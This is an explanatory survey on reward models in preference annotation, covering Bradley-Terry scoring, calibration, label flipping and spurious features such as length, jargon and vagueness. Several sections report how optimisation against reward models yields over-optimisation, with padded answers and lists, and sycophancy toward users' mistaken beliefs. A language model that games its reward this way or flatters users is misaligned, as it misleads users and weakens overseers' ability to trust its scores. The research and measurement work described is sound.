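# Reward models as guides to preference annotation: spurious features, over-optimisation and agreement with human judgement

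## What is a reward model, and how can its scores guide annotation?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred. The trained network can then score answers when asking people would be too slow or too expensive. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

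*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from contractors' choices between video clips one or two seconds long. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied it to general-purpose assistants, and its procedure became the standard for later work.

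Human labels are expensive, so annotation teams also use reward model scores to choose which new pairs people label, to accept or change labels without human review, or as information shown to labellers. All three practices are called guided annotation here. Whether guided annotation is wise depends on how closely the scores track what people prefer, and that question is hard to ask properly without knowing what a score means.

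### From one choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, discusses a pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL gave only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, but the dataset doesn't record why. The annotator may have chosen it because it was correct, or because it was longer, more polite or more cautious. A reward model may learn to favour any of these features, including spurious ones such as length, which predict the label without making an answer better.

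Projects often collect many pairs at once by having annotators rank several answers. The InstructGPT team had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

Developers usually build the scorer from a pretrained language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that turns the network's internal representation of the text into a single number. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, that representation is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of them. The network scores the two answers separately, each together with the prompt.

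The Bradley–Terry model links the two scores to the annotator's choice. It assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B is the logistic function σ of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The score of the labelled winner minus the score of the labelled loser is the reward margin, *m*. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

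$$L = -\log \sigma(m)$$

| Reward margin | Predicted chance that an annotator picks the labelled winner | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Suppose the network gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 1.0. The margin is 1, and the model predicts that 73% of annotators would prefer the Ramaphosa answer, as this one did. If training widens the margin to 3, the prediction rises to 95% and the loss falls nearly to zero. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the margin equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong outcome, so it is 0.05 for a pair at a margin of 3 and 0.95 for a pair at −3. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order.

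According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), the formula assumes that every answer has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between the biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution. Annotators also sometimes make mistakes, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. On that assumption, a margin of 3 predicts 91% agreement instead of 95%, and no margin predicts more than 95%.

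Preference datasets also contain few comparisons per answer, whereas Bradley–Terry models suit contests in which the same players meet repeatedly, as in chess ratings. Sun and colleagues cite a public chatbot leaderboard on which 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. An answer in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. That is too little to determine its score, so the network has to infer the score from other answers with similar features. This allows a reward model to score an answer that nobody has judged, but it also means that one mistaken association can affect thousands of scores.

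### What the number means

Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the margin at 1, the prediction at 73% and the loss at 0.31. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because any term that depends only on the prompt cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. Preference pairs therefore determine only the differences between scores within a prompt. A score of 4 for a recipe and 2 for a piece of legal advice does not show that the recipe is the better answer. Comparisons across prompts would show how these constants differ between prompts, and Sun and colleagues argue for collecting them, but annotators normally compare answers to a single prompt.

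Raw scores from two reward models are not directly comparable, because the zero point differs between training runs, so researchers set it by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that answers written by the labellers averaged zero. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each reward model's scores so that answers from the starting model, before any optimisation against those scores, averaged zero.

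Margins are more useful because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks the higher-scored answer, and odds mean the same on every prompt. But this holds only if the reward model is calibrated, so that annotators pick the higher-scored answer in, for example, about 73% of pairs with a margin of 1. Good ranking does not guarantee calibration. Doubling every score keeps the order of each pair but turns a margin of 1 into a margin of 2, which raises the predicted agreement to 88%. Poor calibration may matter little for training a language model; Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model needs only to rank answers correctly for that purpose. When a decision depends on the confidence itself, as when a system passes doubtful cases to a person, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls for a separate calibration step. The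 textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces downstream, and never reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, observe that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement between people only by shrinking the margin. A margin near zero may mean that everyone finds the two answers equally good, or that half the population strongly prefers one and half the other. It may also mean that the network has seen nothing similar and has no basis for a guess. An annotation team would want to treat these cases differently, but cannot tell them apart from the margin alone, even if it is calibrated.

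### Policies, proxies and gold rewards

Much of the evidence on reward models comes from experiments that raise the scores of answers and measure how their quality changes. The language model that produces the answers is called the policy. The proxy reward is the score from the learned reward model being optimised, and the gold reward is the standard the experimenters treat as the truth. Ideally that standard would be human judgement, but measuring it precisely takes a great many labels. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the winner, and trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. This makes the gold reward easy to measure at any point, but the gold model is a neural network of the same family as the proxies and may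 share blind spots with them that people do not have.

The simplest way to raise the score is best-of-n sampling, which draws *n* answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This leaves the policy unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

Either way, the answers drift from what the starting policy would have produced, and KL divergence measures how far. For each answer from the optimised policy, we divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over many answers, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies behave identically. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 0.6 nats for the best of 4 answers, 5.9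 for the best of 1,000 and about 10 for the best of 60,000. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to discourage drift. They do this to guard against over-optimisation, the range in which further increases in the proxy reward lower the gold reward or human preference.

### Three uses of scores in annotation

Reward models can help select which pairs people label. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the same data, had each predict the winner of many unlabelled pairs, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes later groups that applied such ensembles to fixed pools of answers, or trained a policy to produce answers on which the reward models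 disagree.

Other methods use the margin between the two answers' scores. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, start from a result in classical statistics that the information in a comparison grows with the difference between the two answers' features and with *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted chance that the first answer wins. The value of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for a tie, 0.20 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. Their analogy is a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about either player. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also directs questions to near-ties. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) applies the same idea but uses a stronger language model instead of an annotator.

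When the score is used to select pairs for annotation, it only has to rank them roughly by how informative a label would be. Since a person still supplies every label, a bad ranking mostly wastes money. It can also do harm by leaving out pairs on which the reward model is confident and wrong, because these have a large margin and a rule that selects near-ties will never send them to an annotator.

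**Accepting or flipping labels without a person.** In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) have a general-purpose language model label every pair, then train a reward model on those labels and sort the pairs by reward margin. They keep labels with high margins, which fit the patterns that dominate the data, and flip labels with strongly negative margins, which contradict those patterns. The two thresholds are equal in size and opposite in sign, so if labels with margins above 2 count as reliable, those below −2 are flipped. People begin their labelling at that lower threshold. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes an earlier method that uses no annotators, in which a model labels the pairs and only the confident cases are kept.

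Here the score margins need to be calibrated. If a team accepts 10,000 labels at a margin of 3 and the margins are calibrated, annotators would reverse about 470 of them. If true agreement at that margin is only 85%, they would reverse 1,500, and the team would have no way of noticing. Xu and colleagues also compute margins on the same pairs that trained the reward model, and networks tend to assign higher confidence to examples they have already fitted. As a safeguard, they show people a small sample of the high-margin pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. This can expose a gross mismatch between the language model's labels and the user's wishes, but the sample is hardly large enough to calibrate the margins.

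One way to guide annotation is to show the annotator a model's score or judgement. Human annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 had help from external tools and leading language models. An annotator and a model may catch each other's mistakes, but only if those mistakes are independent. Suppose each picks the better answer 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%, so a label on which they agree is correct 94% of the time. If they err on the same pairs, a label on which they agree is still correct only 80% of the time.

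A reward model's errors may not be independent of an annotator's, for two reasons. The model learns from people's choices, so whatever misleads annotators in general is likely to affect its scores too. An annotator who sees the score before deciding may also simply adopt it. Doing so is over-reliance when the model is wrong and the annotator would have done better alone, and it turns independent errors into shared ones.

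### Choices and considered preferences

A score can track human preference in the sense that it predicts which answer an annotator will pick. Researchers can test this directly on held-out pairs, but disagreement between annotators limits how accurate any model can be. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they judged independently, even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single labeller on only 73% to 84% of pairs, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

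A more demanding standard is whether the score predicts what people would endorse on reflection, with time to think and the relevant facts, which annotators usually lack. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements shaped by instructions and time pressure, and warns that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown, and that preferences can shift as a person labels many examples in a row. An annotator who didn't know who governs South Africa might have picked GPT-4's answer for its careful tone, and would then have been just as likely to pick it if the two names had been swapped. It is also unsettled whose reflection should count. Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should be an average over everyone, a subgroup's view or each individual's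 own.

The two standards differed within the InstructGPT project. When collecting training labels, the team prioritised helpfulness to the user. For the final evaluation, it told labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness because, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains, those were what the team really cared about. A reward model could have predicted every training label and still given higher scores to answers that labellers would mark down in the final evaluation.

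## Why do reward models learn features that do not make answers better?

Reward models learn to give higher scores to long, flattering or jargon-heavy answers partly because such answers won slightly more often in their training data. The training loss depends only on which answer won, not on the reason it won.

The slight preference for longer answers can start with the annotators, who may read length as a sign of effort. It can also come from how a team collected the pairs. If the better of two language models happens to write more, annotators will choose its longer answers for their quality, and length will predict the label without having caused it. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents this as a causal diagram in which length is a confounder, a variable that influences the score and is also correlated with the qualities people want.

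Suppose annotators prefer answers with a worked example, and a worked example always adds 100 words. One reward model could raise an answer's score only for the example, and another could raise it by the same amount only for the extra 100 words. Both models would produce the same margin on every pair, and therefore the same loss, so the loss doesn't favour either one. Which one the network learns depends on other things, such as how easily it can compute each feature, and length is easy to compute.

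Mistaking length for quality does no harm while the longer answers are also the better ones. It begins to matter when the model scores answers unlike those in its training data, because the model still gives longer answers higher scores.

### An example with invented numbers

This example is constructed. Every pair in a dataset has one answer of 200 words and one of 300, and the longer answer wins 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% chance of winning corresponds to a margin of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. A reward model whose score is linear in length therefore adds 0.405 for every 100 words. When it compares an answer of 1,200 words with one of 200, the margin is ten times as large:

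$$\sigma(10 \times 0.405) = \sigma(4.05) \approx 0.98$$

The model predicts that 98% of annotators would choose the longer answer. No annotator has seen an answer that long, and annotators only mildly preferred the longer answers they did see.

The linear rule is also only one of many that fit the data perfectly:

| Rule for the score | 300 words against 200 | 1,200 words against 200 |
|---|---|---|
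| Every 100 words adds 0.405 | 60% | 98% |
| Words add 0.405 per 100 up to 300 words, then nothing | 60% | 60% |
| As above, but every 100 words beyond 300 costs 0.2 | 60% | 20% |

More pairs of the same kind cannot show which of these rules is true. With 10,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the gain per 100 words runs from about 0.365 to 0.445, and the linear rule predicts between 97% and 99% for the long answer. A million pairs would narrow that range further, but the prediction would still be wrong if the third rule is the true one.

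A quantity is non-identifiable if the data cannot determine it, however many observations there are. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores is non-identifiable but harmless because it cancels within a pair of answers, whereas confounded features do not cancel and can cause harm. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data regardless of sample size, and that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

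A different kind of pair would help, such as a 1,200-word answer against a 200-word one, or two answers of equal length where only one has a worked example. Guided annotation that selects near-ties would skip the first pair, because its margin of 4.05 is too large.

Real reward models show the same indeterminacy, although they are not linear in length. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each. They repeated this at three model sizes and on several datasets, including conversations with an assistant and summaries of Reddit posts. The 25 models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the middle size, their accuracy on the conversations averaged 68.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Yet when two models from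 different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. The preference data determined how the models behaved on ordinary pairs but only partly determined which answer each would rank first.

### Length in the labels and in the scores

Length is the best-documented of these features. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, with upvotes as the labels. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers to each prompt, with instructions designed to make one better and the other worse.

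| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length, among eight answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain in training not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer would be right 55.7% of the time. The reward model improved on that by less than six percentage points, but its scores followed length closely. The last row comes from reinforcement learning against each reward model. Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so almost all of the gain came from longer answers. The higher figure for Stack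 is partly an artefact, since the answers there were already close to the maximum length before training.

They also tracked the margin on each training pair over several passes through the data. Most margins stayed near zero, which suggests that the models had trouble learning from those pairs. The large positive margins were mostly on pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer. The strongly negative margins, where the model confidently favoured the answer people had rejected, were overwhelmingly on pairs in which people had preferred the shorter one.

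This is a problem for the label-flipping scheme of Xu and colleagues. If it used a reward model like these, the scheme would keep choices that favour long answers and reverse many that favour short ones. A reward model trained on the resulting labels would then learn a stronger preference for length than the annotators had.

A reward model can still favour longer answers after the labels are balanced for length. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs from each dataset until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT it disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance, so the original model may have learned little besides length. They suspect that a small set of easy, length-biased examples dominates training even after balancing.

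Eisenstein and colleagues show that training can greatly amplify a small bias in preference data. In their summarisation data, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more from the original post. After reinforcement learning against reward models trained on these labels, the policy's summaries had doubled in length and shared twice as much text with the post.

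The account so far does not easily explain their result on lists. In the conversation data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained a list, so the labels showed no visible imbalance. After training, roughly half of the policy's answers contained lists. This happened with three of the five reward models tested and with the average of all five. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Alternatively, lists may have tended to accompany something annotators disliked. A reward model that penalises the disliked feature must then give lists a positive weight to reproduce the even split. Either way, a team that checks its labels for imbalances one feature at a time can miss a feature that its reward model will favour.

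Averaging several reward models does not remove an error that they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, the policy optimised against it converges on the one that suits the models' average reward, in which only independent errors cancel out.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to affirm what the user believes even when the user is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices, to test whether preference data encourages sycophancy. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated views. A Bayesian logistic regression then estimated how much each feature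 changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the other features held equal. This is the same as fitting a Bradley–Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of the features.

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. In separate tests, people and reward models usually preferred a correction, but sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed the user's mistake.

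These effects are modest, and newer evidence makes them look more benign. An answer that agrees with a user who is right is a good answer, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether the user's claim was valid as well as how far each answer agreed with it. Its automated grader matched the majority view of three human judges on 92% of test items. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between answers from different models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

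In HH-RLHF, the gap was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim and only 3.4 when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships. This is roughly the pattern careful annotators would produce. Chatbot Arena looks worse, with a gap of 23.4 points for invalid moral and personal claims and 14.2 for valid factual ones. In Community Alignment, the gap for invalid moral and personal claims was slightly negative.

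A reward model can learn the wrong feature even when the labels are sensible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if a dataset is full of valid claims, its labels may reward agreement for good reasons, yet the model may still learn a general association between agreement and reward. If users are usually right, labels that favour agreement are nearly the same as labels that favour correctness, and they differ only in the minority of pairs where the user is wrong.

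*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when those pairs lead the reward to favour agreement. If a prompt contains a false belief, only mixed pairs matter, which are pairs with one answer that agrees with the belief and one that corrects it. For each mixed pair, the paper converts the proportion of annotators who prefer the agreeing answer to log-odds. If the average over mixed pairs is positive, and the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators correctly, the reward model will on average score agreement above correction.

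Because this is an average of log-odds, strong preferences count for more than they would in a head count. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer agreement on nine of ten mixed pairs, and only 5% do on the tenth. The nine pairs contribute +0.20 each and the tenth contributes −2.94, so the average is −0.11. The reward therefore favours correction, even though most annotators preferred agreement on nine of the ten pairs.

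Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The corrections scored higher on average for most prompts, but the agreeing answers did for roughly 30–40%.

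Whether the reward favoured agreement also predicted the effect of optimisation. On prompts where it did, best-of-*n* sampling produced more sycophantic answers as *n* grew, and on the other prompts it produced fewer. In the paper's analysis, the change depends on the covariance between agreeing and scoring highly among the starting policy's answers. If that policy always corrects a given mistake, there are no agreeing answers to select, so best-of-*n* sampling cannot increase sycophancy even when the reward is biased towards it.

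Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, because someone with a misconception tends to prefer the answer that shares it. The Chatbot Arena figures fit this conjecture, since its voters judge answers to their own questions. But Chatbot Arena differs from the other datasets in many other ways, and nobody has tested the conjecture directly.

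### The annotator's state

Annotators' condition may also affect their labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If 20% of labels came from annotators in this state, and it made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer would rise by 3 points. An even split would become 53% to 47%, and the reward for the comforting style would rise by ln(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12.

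Random mistakes cancel out as labels accumulate, but a consistent shift in one direction stays in the average. Agreement between annotators will not reveal this shift if they all work under the same conditions. Shared conditions also reduce how much information each additional annotator provides. For 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that the labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people.

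These numbers are illustrative. The evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence from preference ranking, and they offer a hypothesis and a plan to test it. But the arithmetic holds for any shared shift, including one caused by a badly worded instruction.

### Testing one feature at a time

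Correlations in ordinary data mix many features together. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, instead built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature, and asked both people and models to choose. They tested five features:

- length, meaning extra words without extra substance;
- structure, chiefly the use of lists;
- jargon that the question does not call for;
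- sycophancy, in the form of validating the user and echoing their language;
- vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones.

To make each pair, GPT-4o first rewrote an ordinary answer to add the feature, following an instruction such as to make it longer and change nothing else. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. Rewriting always changes some wording and tone by accident, but these changes should mostly cancel out because GPT-4o wrote both versions.

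The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature. They took the questions for length, structure and jargon from Chatbot Arena. They generated questions that express an opinion for sycophancy, such as whether modern art is just lazy, and used questions about research on language processing for vagueness, because a vague answer to these is plainly worse. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid annotators judged four of the features, and three of the researchers judged vagueness, which required expertise. The study used four open reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

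People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs and the reward models chose it in 60.1%. For jargon the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The models also chose the vague version about 61% of the time, much more often than people did. On both jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, so tossing a coin would have done no worse. Across all five features they disagreed in 39.4% of pairs. (Bharadwaj and colleagues call this rate miscalibration, but it measures disagreement over winners and not whether predicted probabilities are accurate.)

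Across the five features, the correlation between how much more of a feature one answer had and whether that answer won averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. People mildly disliked these features when they saw them in isolation, while the model tended to score answers with more of them higher.

Two of the features, structure and sycophancy, do not fit this pattern. The reward models picked the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people picked it about as often, and the two disagreed in only about one pair in eight. The reward models picked the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. General-purpose language models acting as judges picked it 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

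To look for the source, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer used a list, that answer had won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it had won 54.4% of the time, yet people chose the jargon version in only 20.9% of the controlled pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators notice a feature more easily when it is isolated. It may also be that in ordinary data the answers with technical terms are more often the expert ones, so that jargon wins only when it comes with expertise. A reward model trained only on ordinary data has little basis for separating the two.

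They then tried to correct the models with additional training data. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, which gave 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they mixed in 250 ordinary examples to keep the data realistic. The table shows the change after further training on this data, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

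| Feature | Change in how often the model picks the version with the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

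Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, hardly changed. But the improvement in agreement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. For structure and sycophancy, disagreement may have risen slightly. The new pairs teach the model that a feature is bad, but it had not been favouring these two more than people did. For length, the model now picked the longer version much less often, closer to the human rate, but it agreed with people on hardly any more pairs because it had not learned which long answers they like.

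The study used only 100 pairs per feature, so the confidence intervals are wide. The human judgements are also noisy, with agreement between annotators ranging from 72% on length to 86% on vagueness. The questions were all single-turn and in English. The study is still the most direct evidence here that reward models favour some features that people do not, because it changes the feature and keeps the rest of the answer roughly fixed.

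### When length is a merit

The longer version in those pairs was mostly padding by design, but in ordinary answers extra words often carry extra information, and people may reasonably prefer them. Singhal and colleagues make this point about their own correlations, and one of their experiments supports it. They trained policies with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated annotators preferred the results to the starting model's answers 56% of the time, close to the 58% achieved with the learned reward model. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text but won only 48% of the time, so training for length had apparently improved something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty on KL divergence discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the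 target length. The simulated annotators were language models, which may themselves be biased towards longer answers.

Lamparth and colleagues define spurious features relative to a fixed list of features and an audit distribution, which is the fixed set of prompts and answers on which researchers test a reward model. A feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once we know the prompt and all the other features on the list. In the earlier example, length is spurious if the list includes "has a worked example". If the list leaves that out, length counts as relevant because it is the only remaining sign of the worked example. Whether length is spurious can also depend on the audit distribution, because longer answers may have more substance in one set and more padding in another.

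A correlation of 0.72 between score and length does not by itself prove that a reward model is wrong. We would also need to know how strongly the true reward correlates with length on the same answers, and nobody observes the true reward. Controlled pairs give better evidence because they compare how the model and people respond to the same change. By this test, the reward models' preference for jargon was an error, but their strong preference for lists was not, because people shared it.

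However, controlled pairs measure only what annotators choose at the time. People picked the flattering version about half the time in the sycophancy test, but some of them might not endorse that choice on reflection.

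## How often do reward scores agree with people on ordinary answers?

When leading open reward models of 2024 scored two ordinary answers from good language models, they gave the higher score to the answer a person had preferred only about 59–64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best models since then reach 70–80%. How good that is depends partly on how often people agree with one another. An average can also hide errors that matter a great deal for guided annotation.

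### Accuracy, calibration and correlation

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the human-preferred answer the higher score. Best-of-*n* accuracy is stricter, because the preferred answer must outscore each of several alternatives. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) measured both on answers to real users' prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge of helpfulness, scored 83.8% on pairs but 70.5% on best-of-*n*. *RMGAP* (2026) also tests consistency, because a model can identify the best answer and still rank the answers differently after a paraphrase.

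Calibration depends on the size of the gap between two scores, which accuracy ignores. Suppose two reward models each rank 70% of pairs correctly. The first always puts the two scores 0.85 apart, which predicts 70% agreement, and the second always puts them 3 apart, which predicts 95%. The average loss is 0.61 for the first model and 0.95 for the second. A model that always gave both answers the same score would have a loss of 0.69, so the second model's probabilities are worse than no information, even though its rankings are useful.

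A reward model's confidence can help to locate its errors even if it isn't calibrated. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a model that draws many scores for each answer, and they treated a pair as uncertain when the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. The model was 80.8% accurate on RMB's helpfulness pairs. When they set aside the most uncertain 30% of pairs, accuracy on the rest rose to 88.1%, which implies about 64% on the pairs they removed. The model still contradicted the label on about 12% of the remaining pairs.

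Correlation is the usual measure when people rate answers on a scale, or when the aim is to rank language models instead of single answers. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison. Three postgraduates rated answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy that had been trained with reinforcement learning, and the researchers plotted these ratings against the scores of two reward models. GPT-J's scores tracked the ratings poorly, and Starling-34B's tracked them reasonably well. The paper gives no correlation coefficients, and each point in its plots is an average over a fifth of a test set. Average scores can agree closely with average ratings even when the scores and ratings of individual answers do not.

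Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows how much a reward model's accuracy on single votes can differ from its correlation with users' overall ranking. It contains 16,038 votes that 6,120 Chatbot Arena users cast between answers from 20 strong language models. Frick and colleagues measured each reward model's accuracy on single votes, excluding ties. They also used each reward model's scores to rank the 20 language models, and computed the Spearman correlation between that ranking and the users' ranking. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

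*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a post by Frick, Li and colleagues, reports the results for the harder prompts. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched only 56.6% of votes, but its ranking of the language models had a correlation of 0.95 with the users' ranking. A baseline that favours longer answers matched more votes, 59.8%, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.34.

A reward model that often disagrees with individual votes can still rank language models correctly if its errors are random. Suppose people prefer language model X to language model Y in 70% of comparisons, and a reward model matches 57% of votes, with random errors. It will then score X higher in 0.7 × 0.57 + 0.3 × 0.43 ≈ 53% of comparisons, so with enough comparisons it will still rank X first. More comparisons do not correct a consistent error, such as favouring length, because it gives a wordy language model the same undeserved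 advantage every time.

### Why 95% on one benchmark can mean 64% on another

*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares older reward models with a new family trained on 26 million preference pairs, which its developers selected using a mixture of human and language-model labels. These are some of the results:

| Model | RewardBench | PPE human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 89.0% | 59.2% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.4% | 60.6% |
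| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3% | 63.6% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.1% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2% | 65.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 93.7% | 70.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 96.4% | 77.3% |
| The same, with extra pairs whose labels the developers flipped | 97.8% | 79.8% |

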